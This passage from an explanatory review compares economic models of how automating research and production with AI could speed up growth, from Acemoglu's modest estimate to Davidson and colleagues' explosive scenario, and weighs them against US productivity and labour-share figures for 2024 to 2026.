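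Still, adding 1% to the labour supply raises US output by about 0.6%, twice the effect of research even on the more generous estimate. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Companies have a further reason to automate ordinary work first, because they can keep most of the savings, while much of the benefit of a discovery goes to others.

Epoch AI adds that an AI able to do all of a scientist's job would need to operate equipment, manage long projects and work with other people. An AI with those abilities could also do most other jobs, so widespread automation of ordinary work should come before full automation of science. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for AI research, where the experiments run on computers and an AI system can start them without handling physical equipment.

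### Automating research and production together

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) supplied the basic theory of automated research. As Besiroglu and colleagues describe it, a single step towards automating research can permanently raise growth. If automation continues until machines do all research, growth has no upper limit as long as θ is above 0.

This condition holds if doubling all research inputs doubles the flow of ideas. Machines then have the full exponent of 1, and the equation becomes Ȧ = B K A^θ. Capital grows in step with knowledge, so 1% more knowledge leads to (1 + θ)% more new ideas each year, and growth speeds up if that increase is more than 1%. The condition is much harder to meet if research inputs have diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.42, the lower of the two pooled totals from the vision papers, θ must be above 0.58.

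If machines also produce all goods, growth can explode even when θ is strongly negative. Output no longer needs workers, so better technology raises the growth rate of capital, and the larger capital stock supports more research. Aghion, Jones and Jones noted this possibility but stressed that a few tasks machines can't do could prevent it.

Jones and Tonetti extended an earlier model and calibrated it to US history. In their version, firms automate a research or production task when machines become cheaper than people. New ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which produces more ideas. They set θ at −2.

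In the first calibration, machines keep improving relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in American business since 1950. Annual growth rises only from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Through 2075, the results are nearly the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people. In the second calibration, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improve relative to people by 9.5 points a year. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

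For the calibration, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on the 3.6-point gap falls to 0.1 points. The slow path for business is therefore much less certain than its specific dates make it seem.

### Feedback between fields and through investment

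In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that the effect could be much larger. In their model, research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

An invented example shows why links between fields matter. Suppose 1% better software raises the flow of new software ideas by 0.8% and the flow of new chip designs by 0.3%, while 1% better chips raise the flow of chip designs by 0.8% and of software ideas by 0.3%. Neither field could sustain its growth alone, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, both flows rise by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. If better software did nothing for chip design, progress in both fields would slow down, even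 though better chips still helped software.

With many fields, one puts all these effects in a matrix and checks whether its largest eigenvalue, which plays the role of the 1.1 in the example, exceeds 1. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of research tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this outcome if task automation advances fast enough.

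Cunningham and colleagues apply the same approach to AI companies and derive how strong the investment loop has to be. If compute makes up 67% of research effort, their calibration gives the software loop a strength of about 0.19, short of the 1 it needs. Higher output can make up the difference by funding more compute for training and research. If the effect of extra data is left out, their formula implies that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise output by about 7.5%.

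Output would have had to more than triple over the 16-point rise used in that calibration, and US output came nowhere near that. But the formula can also describe a single AI company, with revenue in place of GDP, and a tripling is much more plausible for a company. Investment could therefore accelerate AI progress long before the national economy accelerates, at least until the companies' orders drive up the price of chips.

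The six-year result depends above all on fully automating software research, which no laboratory has done. It also requires other sectors to turn new ideas into output quickly. Charles Jones argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Davidson and colleagues don't deny that weak links exist, and they and Jones disagree mainly about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks.

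### Acceleration that stays inside AI research

AI research might speed up without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output but don't feed back into AI research.

Narrow capabilities could advance faster than general ones because AI systems learn most easily where a computer can check the result. A computer can test a program's speed or check a proof within minutes, but the quality of a business decision may take years to become clear, and data on such decisions are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think the easily checked work would include much of mathematics and programming, so there would be some effect on the economy, though a very uneven one.

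They express the idea as a condition on how strongly broad capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each 1% rise in efficiency raises its growth rate by 0.2% and weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3%. Once efficiency has improved a thousandfold, it is growing at four times its initial rate, but broad capabilities are growing at only half theirs, so people outside the laboratory would see progress slow even as it accelerated rapidly inside.

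Staff data from OpenAI and Google suggest that the gap already exists, since AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. The gap could close later if skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to others, but nobody has measured how far they do well enough to know.

### The forecasts side by side

| Source | Forecast | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth for ten years | AI helps to produce goods and services, with little effect on research |
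| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year for ten years | A reworking of Acemoglu's estimate with different empirical choices |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Productivity growth of 2.1% to 2.4% in the long run | All research becomes as capital-intensive as computer vision; θ is 0.5 |
| Jones and Tonetti, business | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Automation continues as it has since 1950; σ is 0.3 and θ is −2 |
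| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Growth near 10% by 2040, infinite income before 2060 | All machines improve as fast as computers, and no essential task needs people forever |
| Epoch AI | Growth perhaps ten times today's rate or more, with no date | AI automates most ordinary work, and the larger economy reinvests its output |
| Davidson and colleagues | Infinite output within six years | AI does all software research and 5% of research tasks elsewhere |

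The forecasts cover different periods and use different measures, so they conflict less than they appear to. Acemoglu's forecast for the next ten years of office work and Besiroglu and colleagues' forecast for the next century of research could both be right. But Jones and Tonetti's two calibrations use the same model and can't both be right. Which calibration is closer to the truth depends on whether machines for ordinary tasks start to improve as fast as computers have.

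The six-year forecast is best read as a claim that growth would become extremely fast before some limit outside the model stopped it. Even modest changes in the growth rate add up if they last. Benjamin Jones compares growth of 1.8% a year with growth of 2.6%. Over 150 years, the slower rate multiplies living standards by about 15 and the faster one by nearly 50.

### Productivity statistics in 2026

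Output per hour at US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). One strong quarter is weak evidence of a boom, because quarterly rates are erratic. A year earlier, the quarter's annual rate was 4.9%, but the increase over 12 months was only 1.9%, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026).

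Annual figures are steadier. The Polish news article *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (Parkiet, 2026) reports revised productivity growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has therefore slowed since 2024, while AI systems have improved greatly.

Growth looks stronger over a longer period. The Tribune gives an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The difference of 0.7 points happens to equal Aghion and Bunel's estimate of what AI could add, but AI can't explain all of the increase because the later period starts three years before ChatGPT came out.

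Faster growth in output per hour would not prove that research had improved. Companies are spending heavily on AI equipment, which raises output per worker even if nobody discovers anything. The Business Times also links 2025's strong figures to weak hiring, since employers were unsure how many staff they would need. Total factor productivity is a better test, and its recent growth has been close to the long-run average.

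These numbers are evidence against a large effect so far, but they can't distinguish between most of the forecasts. An extra 0.1 points a year would be too small to detect in a series that fell by 0.9 points between 2024 and 2025. The slow path in Jones and Tonetti's model would be as hard to detect for decades. The fast paths are easier to test, because growth above 6% by 2030 would be obvious in the growth figures.

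Labour's share of output may be an earlier sign. It fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share eventually falls to zero if machines can do everything and rises to 100% if some tasks always need people. A long decline would be evidence for the explosive scenarios, though labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.
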